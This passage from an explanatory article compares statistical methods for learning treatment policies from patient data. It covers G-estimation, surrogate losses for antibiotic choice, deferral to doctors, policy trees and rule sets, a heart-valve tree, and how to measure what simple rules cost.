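Y = m(x) + A × (x · β) + noise

Here m(x) is the expected outcome without the treatment, and it can have any shape. The treatment contrast is x · β, so the policy is to treat a patient when x · β is positive.

Nobody knows m, so the analyst puts in an estimate m̂, which may be wrong. G-estimation, a method by the statistician James Robins, then chooses the β that solves

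sum over patients of [Y − m̂(X) − A × (X · β)] × [A − π(X)] × X = 0

where π(X) is the probability that a patient with features X receives the treatment. At the true β, the first bracket contains only noise and the error in m̂. This error is the same for treated and untreated patients with the same features, while A − π(X) averages zero among them, so the error drops out of the sum on average.

For example, suppose that doctors treat a quarter of a certain kind of patient and that m̂ is 8 points too low for all of them. Before multiplying by X, the error adds 8 × 0.75 = 6 to the sum for each treated patient and 8 × (−0.25) = −2 for each untreated patient. There are three untreated patients for every treated one, so these amounts add up to zero, and they would do so whatever the size of the error.

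The method also works if m̂ is right and π is wrong, because the first bracket then contains only noise. Mo and Liu prove this double robustness for a family of methods that solve similar equations. Instead of m̂, A-learning subtracts an estimate of the patient's average outcome over both options, which is equivalent for a single decision. Residual-based learning subtracts a prognostic prediction and fits a line to what remains, weighting each patient by one over the probability of the treatment received. Another version fits a linear model by weighted least squares, giving each patient the weight |A − π(X)|. In the example above, one treated patient gets a weight of 0.75 and three untreated patients get 0.25 each, so the two groups have equal total weight, as they would in a trial that assigned treatment by coin flip.

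Double robustness is a guarantee about very large samples. With fewer patients, a bad m̂ still adds noise, which multiplied the number of patients needed by five in an earlier example from Mo and Liu. Their method, E-learning, reduces this noise by giving less weight to patients whose outcomes the working model predicts badly. If the feature in that example is normally distributed, the ideal weights reduce the factor of five to about 2.3.

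The difference can be large when there are many features. In one of Mo and Liu's simulations with three treatments, the contrasts were exactly linear, but the prognostic part was not, and the noise variance differed between patients. With 100 features and 1,600 patients, Q-learning with linear models chose the wrong treatment for 56% of test patients, while guessing at random would be wrong for 67%. Residual-based learning was wrong for 43% and E-learning for 25%.

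All these methods assume that the contrast is linear. Qian and Murphy's example has no prognostic part, so the error comes entirely from the curved contrast, and a linear contrast model would produce the same flawed rule. Yes-or-no outcomes often have curved contrasts, because a feature that shifts two drugs' log-odds equally still changes the gap between their probabilities. The best policy can still be linear when the contrast is curved.

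### Drug choice as classification

The direct approach looks for the policy without modelling the contrast. With two options coded as A = 1 and A = −1, a linear policy recommends 1 when its score f(x) = θ · x is at least zero and −1 otherwise. Inverse-probability weighting estimates its value from the patients whose actual treatment agrees with it. Maximizing that estimate is the same as minimizing the weighted disagreement

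(1/n) × the sum, over patients whose treatment differs from the recommendation, of Y_i / p_{A_i}(X_i)

This is a classification problem. The label is the treatment the patient received, and patients who did well on it get more weight.

It is a hard problem for a computer because a small change in θ usually changes nobody's recommendation. The function is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, so there is no slope to follow. Outcome weighted learning, which Zhao, Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2012, replaces each disagreement with the hinge loss

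max(0, 1 − A_i × f(X_i))

The loss is zero if the score favours the treatment the patient received by at least 1, and grows steadily as the score moves the other way. The sum of these losses is convex (bowl-shaped), so a computer can find its lowest point quickly even with many features. This kind of replacement is called a surrogate loss.

The original method used only the outcome and the treatment probability, which makes it unstable when some treatments are rare. Zhao and colleagues use doubly robust scores instead. Each patient contributes a term for each option, and a negative score counts in favor of the other option. In the worked example of doubly robust scores, a patient in whom the drug failed got −1.2, which would count against the drug with a weight of 1.2. The models behind the scores can be forests or neural networks, because they are used only to train the policy, and a doctor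 needs only θ to understand a recommendation.

### A loss for four antibiotics

Boominathan and colleagues needed a loss for four drugs. They gave each drug a a linear score f_a(x) = θ_a · x and converted the scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

s_a(x) = exp f_a(x) / Σ_b exp f_b(x)

This conversion is known as the softmax. Their loss, the multinomial deviance, is

L = − the average over patients of Σ_a r(a) × log s_a(x)

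where r(a) = w × Y(a) + (1 − w) × (1 − C(a)) is the reward from the expected-reward rule, with the laboratory result in place of a prediction. Because the laboratory results are complete, the training needs no treatment probabilities.

The loss leads to the right choice if the scores can take any value for any kind of patient. Fix the features x and write R_a for the expected reward of drug a for such patients. Their part of the loss is

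−Σ_a R_a × f_a + (Σ_b R_b) × log Σ_b exp f_b

This is convex in the scores as long as no reward is negative, so the minimum lies where every slope is zero. The slope with respect to f_a is −R_a + (Σ_b R_b) × s_a. Setting it to zero gives

s_a = R_a / Σ_b R_b

Each drug's share is therefore proportional to its expected reward, and the drug with the highest score has the highest expected reward.

The invented patient from the comparison of thresholding and expected reward had rewards of 0.833, 0.736, 0.845 and 0.836 at w = 0.88. Dividing each by their sum, 3.25, gives ideal shares of 25.6%, 22.6%, 26.0% and 25.7%. Ciprofloxacin has the largest share and is chosen, as it was under expected reward maximization. The shares are close together even though the drugs' probabilities of working range from 0.70 to 0.96.

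### Adding "defer to the doctor"

A program that comments on every prescription may soon be ignored, since doctors already receive too many computer alerts. Boominathan and colleagues therefore trained a version that can leave the decision to the doctor. They added deferral as a fifth action, with its own linear score and the reward

r(defer) = r(the drug the doctor chose) + λ

where λ is a small bonus for not interfering. Nothing else in the training changes.

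With w = 0.92, the reward is 1 for a first-line drug that works, 0.92 for a second-line drug that works, and 0.08 for a first-line drug that fails. If λ = 0.05, deferring to a doctor who prescribed a working first-line drug has a reward of 1.05, which is higher than for any drug the policy could choose. If the doctor prescribed ciprofloxacin (second-line) when nitrofurantoin (first-line) would have worked, deferring has a reward of 0.97, so choosing nitrofurantoin is better. With λ above 0.08, deferring would have the higher reward even in this case, and avoiding an unnecessary second-line drug would no longer justify overriding the doctor. The doctor's choice and the laboratory result are not available to the policy in advance, so it learns from the features when deferring gives a higher reward on average.

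As the share of deferred cases rose from 45% to 85%, the policy's advantage over doctors in the remaining cases grew, because it had learned to act where doctors did worst. It reduced inappropriate therapy by 3.1 percentage points, up from 2.0, and second-line use by 29 points, up from 20. But the benefit across all patients shrank, because the policy acted on far fewer of them. Reducing inappropriate therapy by 2.0 points in 55% of cases gives a reduction of 1.1 points overall, while 3.1 points in 15% of cases gives about 0.5.

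Boominathan and colleagues count easy deferral as a significant advantage of the direct approach, since an indirect approach would need a model of how doctors behave. This advantage may be smaller than it seems, because the records already show the reward from each doctor's choice. An analyst could fit a fifth outcome model to those rewards and compare its predictions with those of the other four.

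### A simulation with a simple rule and complicated outcomes

On the real antibiotic data, the direct and indirect approaches performed about equally well. To show that they can differ, Boominathan and colleagues simulated patients with ten independent, normally distributed features and three treatments. The probability that treatment a works is

σ(X_a + g(X))

where σ is the S-shaped logistic curve. The term g(X) is the same for all three treatments and contains the squares of features 4 to 10 and products of pairs of features. Because σ always rises, the best policy simply picks the treatment with the largest of X₁, X₂ and X₃. But g has coefficients larger than 1 in size, so it has much more influence on whether a treatment works than X_a does.

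A linear policy trained directly with the multinomial deviance did better than one derived from three separate logistic regressions over a wide range of sample sizes, and it came close to the best possible result with far fewer patients. The comparison used 25 random training sets of each size and a test set of a million simulated patients, counting only those for whom some treatments worked and others failed.

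Whether the logistic regressions failed because their form was wrong depends on which products g contains. Suppose the products involve only features 4 to 10, and reversing the signs of all seven features leaves g unchanged. Patients with these signs reversed are then equally common and have the same chances of success. With unlimited data, the best logistic model must therefore give these features a weight of zero, because each weight has to equal its own negative. By the same argument, X₂ and X₃ get no weight in the model for treatment 1, which reduces to an intercept plus a positive multiple of X₁. The three treatments play identical roles, so the models for treatments 2 and 3 have the same intercept and the same multiplier, applied to X₂ and X₃. Choosing the treatment with the highest predicted chance of success then means choosing the one with the largest of X₁, X₂ and X₃, which is the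 best policy.

Under that condition, the separate models predict outcomes badly but still lead to perfect treatment choices once they have enough data, so the gap in the simulation would come from how efficiently the two methods use a limited sample. But the published formula allows any pairs. A product such as X₁X₅ would break the symmetry, because the effect of X₁ on treatment 1 would depend on X₅. The three models could then have different slopes, and the resulting policy could remain wrong even with unlimited data.

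Penalty tuning may explain part of the gap. The three logistic regressions use the same patients, so the chance errors from g should be similar in each and largely cancel in the comparison. But the researchers chose the penalty's type and strength by cross-validation. If they did so separately for each treatment, the coefficients would have shrunk by different amounts in each model, which is the failure that Nie and Wager describe for pairs of lassos. Repeating the simulation with one penalty for all three models would test this.

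### How a straight line can mislead the training

The proof for the multinomial deviance treats each kind of patient separately. Linear scores don't allow this, because changing a weight to suit young patients also changes the scores of old ones. The guarantee in Zhao and colleagues likewise assumes that the score can be any function.

*Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* (Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov, 2021) studies what happens without this freedom. For example, suppose there are three equally large age groups, and drug B is better than drug A for the young and the old but worse for the middle group. A linear score in age cannot assign B to both the young and the old without also assigning it to the middle group, so at least one group gets the wrong drug.

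| Age group | Benefit of B over A | Scores for "B for everyone" | Scores for "B only for the old" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | +2 | 1 | −3 |
| Middle | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| Old | +4 | 1 | 1 |
| Benefit lost | | 3 | 2 |
| Total hinge loss | | 6 | 8 |

Giving B only to the old is the better policy, because it loses 2 points of benefit instead of 3. But a straight line that reaches 1 for the old and −1 for the middle group must fall to −3 for the young. The hinge loss grows with the distance, so the young add 2 × 4 = 8 to the total loss, and minimizing it gives B to everyone. Minimizing the logistic loss, which is the two-option version of the multinomial deviance, also gives B to everyone. A line fitted to the benefits by least squares also recommends B for the middle group, so it does no better.

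If the score did not have to be linear, minimizing the hinge loss would select the correct policy. Scores of −1, −1 and 1 describe the same cut-off rule and have a total loss of only 4. Kitagawa and colleagues prove more generally that when the restriction concerns only which groups of patients may receive which treatment, minimizing the hinge loss finds the best permitted policy, even if a better one exists outside the class. Among the surrogate losses in common use, only the hinge loss has this property.

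The logistic loss exaggerates clear-cut cases. Suppose one drug works in 90% of a group and the other in 10%. Choosing the wrong drug loses 0.8 successes per patient, twice as many as in a group where the rates are 70% and 30%, but the mistake is about 4.5 times as bad under the logistic loss. When a restricted policy cannot choose the better drug for every group, training may therefore produce a policy that gets one clear-cut group right and several others wrong, even if this loses more successes overall.

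Kitagawa and colleagues also give two conditions under which the hinge loss still works when the score has a restricted form. First, raising the cut-off on any permitted score must give another permitted policy. Second, for every permitted policy, the class must contain a score that jumps straight from −1 to 1 at the policy's boundary. Linear scores meet only the first condition, while scores that never fall as a feature rises meet both. An analyst could therefore keep this guarantee while learning a rule under which more resistant results never make a drug more likely to be recommended.

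Even then, the computer has to find the exact minimum of the hinge loss. Suppose a treatment helps one group and harms another of equal size, but any permitted policy that treats the first must also treat the second. Treating everyone or no one is right for half the patients. Scores of −0.001 for the first group and 0.001 for the second have almost the lowest possible hinge loss, but they treat only the second group, which is the wrong choice for every patient.

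### Closer substitutes for the real objective

Two methods from 2026 avoid the hinge loss's growing penalty. Zhang and colleagues use a smoothed ramp loss, which never exceeds 2 however far a score lies on the wrong side. In the age example, the total loss is 4 for giving B only to old patients and 6 for giving it to everyone, so training picks the better policy. But the ramp loss is not convex, so their algorithm solves a series of convex problems. Algorithms of this type can stop at a solution that is better than nearby solutions but not the best overall.

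The rest of their method aims for a short list of weights. They estimate each patient's treatment contrast with doubly robust scores, combining regressions, forests and neural networks. They then train the linear policy with an adaptive lasso, which penalizes a weight more heavily the smaller its initial estimate was. This tends to remove unimportant features without shrinking the weights of important ones much. Finally, they drop the features with small weights and train again without a penalty. Features excluded from the policy for ethical reasons can still help estimate the contrasts.

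In simulations with 20 features, only two of which mattered, these policies did better than a causal forest and about as well as R-learning, Nie and Wager's method. Their share of correct choices varied more than R-learning's, probably because their method sometimes dropped a feature that mattered. In the migraine data, the estimated value was 0.47 for giving everyone galcanezumab, 2.11 for the policy with seven features and 3.03 for the one with fifteen. Zhang and colleagues recommend 11 or 15 features and call the seven-feature policy significantly better than giving everyone the same treatment.

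These gains are doubtful. The researchers trained and evaluated the policies on the same patients, which favours longer lists of features. The lower end of the confidence interval for seven features is 0.50, barely above 0.47, and the comparison does not account for uncertainty in the 0.47. The paper also describes the main outcome as a yes-or-no response to treatment. A policy's value cannot exceed 1 on that scale, so it is unclear what the reported values measure.

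Liu and colleagues work directly with the jumps in a linear policy's estimated value instead of using a surrogate. They write this value in terms of Heaviside functions, which switch from 0 to 1 when one treatment's score overtakes another's. The search for the best policy then becomes an integer program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Solving the whole program at once may be impractical, so their algorithm solves a series of smaller versions, each improving on the last policy. The method can handle several treatments.

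Optimizing the estimated value exactly is useful only if the estimate is good. Liu and colleagues give an example with 1,000 people in which the worse of two policies looks better 36.5% of the time, because few people in the data received the treatments it recommends. To limit this, they drop the correction in the doubly robust score when the patient's treatment was too improbable, and rely on the outcome model alone. This adds a small bias but reduces noise. Their analysis assumes the treatment probabilities are known, as in a randomized trial.

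### When predicting first is better

A linear policy trained directly is not always better than one derived from linear outcome models. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways to use the same model. Estimate-then-optimize fits the model to the data as accurately as possible, then makes the best decision according to the model. The integrated approach chooses the model parameters that would have led to the best decisions on past data.

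If the model class does not contain the true model, the integrated approach has lower regret with enough data, because it fits the parameters to give the best decisions. If the class does contain the true model, the regret of both approaches shrinks in proportion to one over the number of observations, but estimate-then-optimize has lower regret on average and is no more likely than the integrated approach to exceed any given amount of regret. This is because maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit such a model, estimates the parameters as precisely as any method can in large samples. The integrated approach ignores information in the data that does not bear on the decision, so its estimates are noisier.

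Elmachtoub and colleagues prove this for decisions that can vary continuously, such as how much stock to order. Their result could apply to drug doses but does not directly cover a choice among four antibiotics. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern for discrete choices. When the linear model was correct, least squares learned a cut-off faster than a direct search did.

In Mo and Liu's simulations with two treatments, ten features, 400 patients and a correct linear model, Q-learning chose the wrong treatment for 5.0% of test patients. Outcome weighted learning, which learns the policy directly, did so for 9.4%, and doubly robust scores reduced the direct approach's error only to 7.6%. Analysts seldom know whether a linear model is correct, but they can train policies both ways and compare their estimated values on patients held out of training.

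## Can flexible outcome models be reduced to a short decision rule?

A readable policy can be a weighted sum or a few questions, and a doctor may find the questions easier to use. The policy can be short even if the outcome models aren't. An analyst can first estimate every patient's outcome under every option with the best model available, however opaque, and then search among short rules for the one with the highest estimated value.

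The usual short rule is a policy tree, a small decision tree with a recommended treatment at each leaf. A doctor reads this one tree instead of comparing outcome models. Zhou, Athey and Wager used this design with doubly robust scores, and Amram and colleagues developed it into a method called Optimal Policy Trees.

### One question for six patients

The search starts from a table with one row per patient and one column per treatment option. Each entry is the patient's outcome under that option, taken from laboratory results or estimated with a doubly robust score. Here is an invented table for the two first-line antibiotics:

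| Patient | Age | Earlier infection resisted TMP-SMX | Nitrofurantoin | TMP-SMX | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | no | 0.88 | 0.80 | +0.08 |
| 2 | 31 | yes | 0.90 | 0.50 | +0.40 |
| 3 | 43 | no | 0.86 | 0.80 | +0.06 |
| 4 | 52 | yes | 0.86 | 0.50 | +0.36 |
| 5 | 66 | no | 0.78 | 0.82 | −0.04 |
| 6 | 75 | no | 0.74 | 0.80 | −0.06 |

A tree of depth one asks a single question. The algorithm tries every possible question, and each one divides the patients into two leaves. Within a leaf, it adds up the scores for each drug and recommends the drug with the larger sum. The tree's total is the sum for the two recommended drugs. Six different ages allow five cut-offs, and the resistance feature adds one more question:

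| Question | Drug if yes | Drug if no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 28? | nitrofurantoin | nitrofurantoin | 5.02 |
| Under 37? | nitrofurantoin | nitrofurantoin | 5.02 |
| Under 48? | nitrofurantoin | nitrofurantoin | 5.02 |
| Under 59? | nitrofurantoin | TMP-SMX | 5.12 |
| Under 71? | nitrofurantoin | TMP-SMX | 5.08 |
| Earlier resistance to TMP-SMX? | nitrofurantoin | nitrofurantoin | 5.02 |

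The best tree asks whether the patient is under 59. Its estimated value is 5.12/6, or 0.853, compared with 0.837 for giving everyone nitrofurantoin.

### Greedy and exact search

Deeper trees are harder to find. A greedy search picks the best first question as if no other question would follow, then does the same inside each leaf, so it can miss questions that are useful only together. Suppose a treatment helps patients who have exactly one of two conditions and does equal harm to those who have both or neither. A tree that asks about both conditions sorts everyone correctly. But if the four groups are the same size, benefit and harm cancel out in each leaf after a question about either condition alone, so a greedy search gains nothing by asking it.

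An exact search considers what comes next. For each possible first question, it finds the best shallower tree for the patients on each side and adds the two totals:

R(d, N) = max over questions of [R(d − 1, left part of N) + R(d − 1, right part of N)]

Here N is a group of patients, d is the number of levels of questions still allowed, and R is the best total a tree can reach. When d = 0, no questions are left, so R is the largest column sum.

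The time needed to find the best decision tree rises steeply with the tree's depth. In *Fast Learning of Optimal Policy Trees*, Cussens, Hatamyar and colleagues (2025) timed a widely used program, policytree, on 2,000 simulated patients with ten continuous features and three treatments. It took 3.6 seconds to find a tree of depth two and 12 hours for depth three. Their own program, which finds trees with the same value, took 14 minutes for depth three. With 10,000 patients, 60 yes-or-no features and two treatments, it cut the time for depth three from 41 minutes to 5.5 seconds.

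Much of the saving in computation comes from skipping splits that cannot beat the best tree found so far. Moving a patient from one side of a split to the other can raise the total by at most the gap between her best and worst scores. Suppose the best tree so far has a total of 90, and the best tree that starts by splitting at age 50 reaches 85. If moving the cut-off to 52 affects three patients, each with a gap of at most 1, the new total cannot exceed 88. That is below 90, so the program doesn't need to calculate it. The program also stores the solution for each group of patients and reuses it when a different order of splits, such as resistance then age instead of age then resistance, leads to the same group.

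Amram and colleagues instead start with a whole tree and keep re-optimizing its splits until no change to a single split improves the tree. This kind of search can stop at a tree that only several simultaneous changes would improve, although they describe the resulting trees as globally optimal.

### Policy trees against regress-and-compare

Amram and colleagues object that regress-and-compare is hard to interpret and that it divides the patients between separate outcome models. The second objection applies partly to their own method, which also starts by fitting separate outcome models and uses all the patients together only when it searches for a tree.

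They compared regress-and-compare with policy trees in nine simulations with two or three treatments. Each simulation had ten features, 100 to 5,000 training patients and 60,000 test patients, and was repeated 100 times. Regress-and-compare used a random forest of 100 trees per treatment, and the policy trees had up to five levels. Policy trees learned faster in four simulations, regress-and-compare did better in four, and the two performed about equally in the other.

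The shape of the treatment contrast explains most of this. In one simulation, the benefit depended on whether a single feature was above a cut-off, while the prognostic part was a sum of five features. The best policy needed only one question, and the policy trees soon had almost no regret. The random forests improved much more slowly because they also had to learn the prognostic part. In another simulation, the contrast contained the squares of five features. As patients were added, every kind of tree levelled off at the same regret, well above that of the forests.

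Equal performance is a good result for a method that also gives a readable policy, but it falls short of the "best-in-class performance" in the paper's abstract. All three authors work for Interpretable AI, the company that sells the method. In the simulations, the variance of the random noise was also at most a tenth of the variance of the treatment contrast, which is rare in medicine. In six further simulations, on choosing doses, the policy trees performed about as well as regress-and-compare.

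### Maximizing value or copying a model

A short tree can also be trained to imitate a more complex model, as when the heart-failure researchers trained their trees to reproduce the predictions of a ridge model. This is called distillation, and the complex model is the "teacher" and the simple one the "student". Training selects the questions that bring the tree's predictions closest to the teacher's estimated contrast, usually in squared error. The tree can therefore go wrong in the same way as a misspecified outcome model, by fitting large differences that don't affect anyone's treatment.

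This happens with the six patients above. Splitting on earlier resistance separates the two large differences, 0.40 and 0.36, from the four small ones and explains 92% of the variation in the contrast. Splitting on whether the patient is under 59 explains only 51%. The imitating tree therefore splits on resistance. It predicts a lead for nitrofurantoin of 0.38 in one leaf and 0.01 in the other, so it recommends nitrofurantoin in both and the split changes no one's treatment. The age split fits the contrast less well but gives two patients a better drug.

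The two kinds of tree tend to agree when they are large enough to reproduce the contrast closely, or when the contrast changes most sharply around zero. They differ when the benefit varies a lot among patients who should all get the same treatment.

Imitation has an advantage when treatment is scarce. If a clinic can treat only 70% of eligible patients, it has to rank them by expected benefit, and the cut-off for treatment is no longer zero. A tree trained to imitate the outcome model predicts the size of the benefit, so the clinic can move the cut-off when its capacity changes, whereas a tree built only to maximize value would need refitting.

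### A forest behind the readable rules

Acharva and Yener (2026), in *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Distillation for Hypothetical State-Intervention Targeting Under Budget Constraints*, tested distillation with a 70% cap. The teachers were a causal forest and a Bayesian causal forest, which models the prognostic part and the contrast with separate sets of trees. The students were a single decision tree and a small forest of five to eight trees. The hypothetical interventions were ending obesity or high blood glucose to prevent diabetes, and undoing a history of smoking to prevent sleep problems. No treatment can undo a history of smoking, so the results are about the method rather than any treatment.

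Among people held out of the fitting, the estimated share who avoided the bad outcome was within 1.1 percentage points of the teacher's for every student. A gap of that size matters more for smoking, where the causal forest's policy had raised the share by only 2.3 points, from 75.1% to 77.4%. Its single-tree student lost 0.75 points, about a third of the gain. No student differed from its teacher by a statistically significant amount, but the samples were too small to rule out losses of this size.

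Policies with similar averages can also select different people. In the obesity data, each policy could select 133 of 190 eligible people, and the causal forest and its single-tree student agreed on 114 of them. Two random selections would share about 93. Near the cut-off, where a small error changes who gets treated, all four students in these data ranked people in an order almost unrelated to their teacher's. Acharva and Yener suggest keeping the teacher for borderline cases when this happens, but doctors would then depend on the opaque model for the closest decisions.

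The true regret is known in a benchmark that combines real features from a programme for infants with simulated outcomes. These are averages over ten simulated data sets:

| Policy | Causal forest as teacher | Bayesian causal forest as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Small-forest student | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Single-tree student | 0.51 | 0.39 |

Treating nobody had a regret of 4.91, so even the single trees captured most of the available benefit. But the single tree had more than five times the regret of the better teacher. Outcome scales varied enormously between the ten data sets, so one or two data sets may dominate these averages.

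The first thing to check about a short rule is whether it determines treatment or only describes a model that does. A small forest has no single set of rules, so Acharva and Yener fitted a shallow tree to its predictions and printed rules from that tree. They state that these rules "do not determine policy allocation", which still depends on the forest. One rule in the glucose analysis describes people aged 25 to 46 with a body mass index of up to 33.75. The forest selected nine of the 19 eligible people who fit this description, and the rule does not show which nine.

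### Rule sets and boxes

A tree can be a clumsy way to write a simple rule. Suppose a policy is to treat patients who are under 60 and have mild symptoms, and also patients who weigh under 80 kg and have never had the drug. A rule set for this policy has two lines, and a patient needs to satisfy only one. The equivalent tree needs four levels and seven leaves, because the questions about weight and earlier treatment have to appear in two places.

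Tschernutter, Hatt and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Learning via Hyperbox Search*, learn sets of rules that each give a permitted range for some or all of the features. Each rule describes a box, which is a rectangle when there are two features and a hyperbox when there are more. The policy treats everyone who falls into at least one box. They calculate that a decision tree may need up to 2dM levels to reproduce M boxes in d features, or 120 levels for five boxes and 12 features. With no limit on length, both trees and rule sets can approximate practically any policy, so the comparison matters only for rules short enough to read.

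Their main simulation had four features and 250 training patients, and the right treatment depended on whether an even or odd number of the features were negative. Hyperbox policies had lower regret than linear scores, decision lists (a series of if-then rules checked in order) and trees. With enough boxes, they did about as well as a neural network. The problem suits hyperboxes, since eight boxes describe the best policy exactly. A four-level tree could too, but the trees came from a greedy search, which has trouble with features that matter only in combination. When just two of the features mattered, decision lists did better than boxes, because the researchers searched all possible lists but stopped the box search early. Every method received the true outcome models, so the results don't include the effect of errors in estimating those models.

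The search can handle about 1,000 patients and fewer than 15 features, and the method covers only two treatments. Tschernutter and colleagues applied it to 1,056 people in an HIV trial, who received either zidovudine alone or zidovudine with zalcitabine. The resulting policy has five boxes, with 28 conditions and 50 numerical limits in total. A doctor has to rule out all five boxes to conclude that a patient should get zidovudine alone.

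For a 30-year-old who weighs 60 kg, has full daily functioning and has a CD8 count of 500, the policy recommends both drugs at a CD4 count of 400, zidovudine alone at 430, and both drugs again at 460. A doctor reading the policy would probably attribute this odd pattern to chance in the data, but would be unlikely to notice it in a neural network.

Eight doctors and two pharmacists rated the interpretability of a linear score, a decision tree and this policy's boxes on a scale from 0 to 10. All but one rated the boxes above the neutral score of 5, and nine said they would consider using them, but the group slightly preferred the tree. This preference is more convincing because the questionnaire's wording favoured the boxes. It described them as the researchers' own new system and the other two as lacking guarantees of accuracy. However, the participants gave only their impressions, and nobody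 tested whether they could work out what the policy would recommend for a new patient.

### Surgery or a catheter for a narrowed heart valve

*An Interpretable AI Tool for SAVR vs TAVR* (Stoumpou, Tysarowski et al., 2025) uses a policy tree for a higher-stakes decision. People with severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the heart's outlet valve, can have the valve replaced by open surgery (SAVR) or through a catheter (TAVR). For patients at low to intermediate risk, it is often unclear which is better.

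Of 1,352 patients at Hartford Hospital, 372 had the necessary CT measurements. The researchers paired surgery and catheter patients with similar characteristics, which left 236 patients. They then fitted one survival forest for each procedure to predict death within five years, and searched for the decision tree with the lowest average predicted mortality. The tree divides patients into five subgroups based on two CT measurements of the aortic root, how strongly the heart pumps, and the level of albumin, a blood protein that tends to be low in frail people. It generally assigns the catheter to patients who are frailer or have weaker hearts or wider anatomy. A cardiologist can compare each of these patterns with the literature, as the researchers did.

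The paper reports mortality in each subgroup as percentages, which convert to these numbers of deaths:

| Subgroup | Recommended | Hartford, surgery | Hartford, catheter | St. Vincent's, surgery | St. Vincent's, catheter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | surgery | 0 of 18 | 2 of 16 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 9 |
| 2 | catheter | 1 of 16 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| 3 | catheter | 1 of 9 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 2 | 14 of 60 |
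| 4 | surgery | 1 of 47 | 5 of 49 | 1 of 23 | 20 of 165 |
| 5 | catheter | 5 of 28 | 3 of 30 | 1 of 8 | 3 of 34 |

In Hartford, the recommended procedure had the lower mortality in every subgroup. But only 18 of the 236 patients died, and in two subgroups the recommended procedure had only one fewer death. Stoumpou and colleagues also chose this tree from several candidates partly because it recommended the procedure not received for 14 of the 18 patients who died, so the lower mortality is weak evidence that the tree works.

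The researchers estimate that following the tree would cut five-year mortality by 20.2% relative to actual practice in Hartford. This figure comes from models trained on the same matched patients as those behind the tree, so errors that the models share would not show up in it. The researchers also fitted separate forests for the two procedures, and note that this gave the tree larger differences in predicted risk to use than a joint model did. Some of those differences may be false effects of the kind that Nie and Wager describe.

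In external validation on 305 patients at St. Vincent's Hospital, also in Connecticut, the estimated reduction was 13.8%. This hospital had no CT measurements, so the researchers estimated them with a method fitted to the Hartford data, and two of the tree's four questions relied on these estimates. Only 36 patients had surgery, and three of the subgroups contain only one or two surgery patients each. In subgroup 3, for which the tree recommends the catheter, 14 of 60 catheter patients died and neither of the two surgery patients did. Sicker patients more often received the catheter at this hospital, which could explain both this result and the apparent success of recommending surgery in subgroup 4.

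### Hidden estimates and unstable cut-offs

When a short rule makes the treatment decisions, a doctor can see exactly who gets which treatment, but not the estimates behind the rule. For example, "TMP-SMX from age 59" doesn't show whether the drug's estimated advantage is 4 percentage points or 40, or whether the estimates come from six patients or six thousand. If the outcome models have missed a confounder, the rule will have the same error.

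Small changes in the estimates can also change the tree's questions. In the six-patient example, raising the nitrofurantoin estimate for the 66-year-old from 0.78 to 0.83 moves the best cut-off from 59 to 71. Every woman between those ages would then get a different drug, although the estimated value of the best tree rises by less than 0.002. An exact search doesn't prevent this, because it finds the best tree for the estimates it is given, including their noise.

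Acharva and Yener found such changes when they switched teachers. For smoking history, both single-tree students used age, education and ethnicity. But income featured prominently in the rules derived from the causal forest, and sex in those from the Bayesian one. They regard the features that recur under both teachers as better evidence than any particular threshold. They also warn that small leaves can have unstable effect estimates. In the glucose analysis, one leaf for people with a body mass index above 43.1 contained six eligible people.

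Faster search makes it practical to check for this by drawing new samples from the same patients, refitting the tree to each and seeing which questions recur. For the data set with 60 yes-or-no features, searching for 200 trees would take almost six days with the older program and about 18 minutes with the one by Cussens and colleagues. If the cut-off changes from sample to sample but the estimated value stays about the same, doctors can treat it as one of several reasonable choices and pick the one that makes the most clinical sense. They also need the number of patients and the outcomes in each leaf. Without these figures, which the valve paper reported, readers could not have seen that two of its five recommendations rest on one death each.

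## How much do simple models cost on real patients?

The performance lost by using a simple policy is the value of a flexible policy minus that of the simple one, with both estimated on patients left out of the fitting. Held-out patients are needed because a flexible model partly fits the noise in its training data, so it looks better on those data than it is. The difference also needs an uncertainty interval, since a gap of one percentage point may be due to chance.

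Suppose researchers test a flexible policy and a simple one on 4,000 women with fully observed outcomes. For most women, both policies succeed or both fail, so these women don't affect the difference in success rates. If only the flexible policy succeeds for 120 women and only the simple one for 80, the simple policy's success rate is lower by 40/4,000, or 1 percentage point. The standard error is about √(120 + 80)/4,000, or 0.35 points, which gives a 95% interval from 0.3 to 1.7 points. Separate intervals for the two policies would hide this difference. Success rates of 91% and 90% each have a margin of about 0.9 points, so their intervals overlap.

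With ordinary records, analysts can compare two policies by averaging the difference between the doubly robust scores of the drugs the policies recommend for each patient. Patients for whom the policies agree contribute zero. Suppose the policies disagree about 400 of the 4,000 women, and doctors used four drugs equally often. Then only about 200 of those 400 women took one of the two drugs in dispute, and the estimate relies on the outcome models for the rest. The interval is therefore usually much wider than with complete laboratory results.

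Evaluations should also compare both policies with the best constant policy, which gives every patient the same treatment and so shows what a hospital could achieve without using patient features. If the constant policy's value is 0.89, the simple policy's 0.90 and the flexible policy's 0.91, the simple policy is only 0.01 lower than the flexible one but loses half of the gain from using patient features. If the flexible policy is no better than the constant one, choosing a simple form loses nothing.

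Papers more often compare a policy with doctors' actual decisions, which doesn't show how much performance is lost by using a simple model. The estimated benefit of the heart-valve tree, for example, is relative to actual practice. A policy can beat doctors merely by giving nearly everyone the drug that works best on average.

### Linear models, forests and doctors in Boston

Boominathan and colleagues split their 15,806 specimens by date, fitting the models on 11,865 from 2007 to 2013 and testing the policies on 3,941 from 2014 to 2016. They excluded from the test set any woman who also appeared in the training set. Testing on later years resembles real use, where a hospital applies a policy to future patients.

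The logistic regressions predicted resistance only a little better than chance (an AUC of 0.5). On the test set, their AUCs were 0.563 for nitrofurantoin, 0.593 for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole and 0.637 for each of the two second-line drugs.

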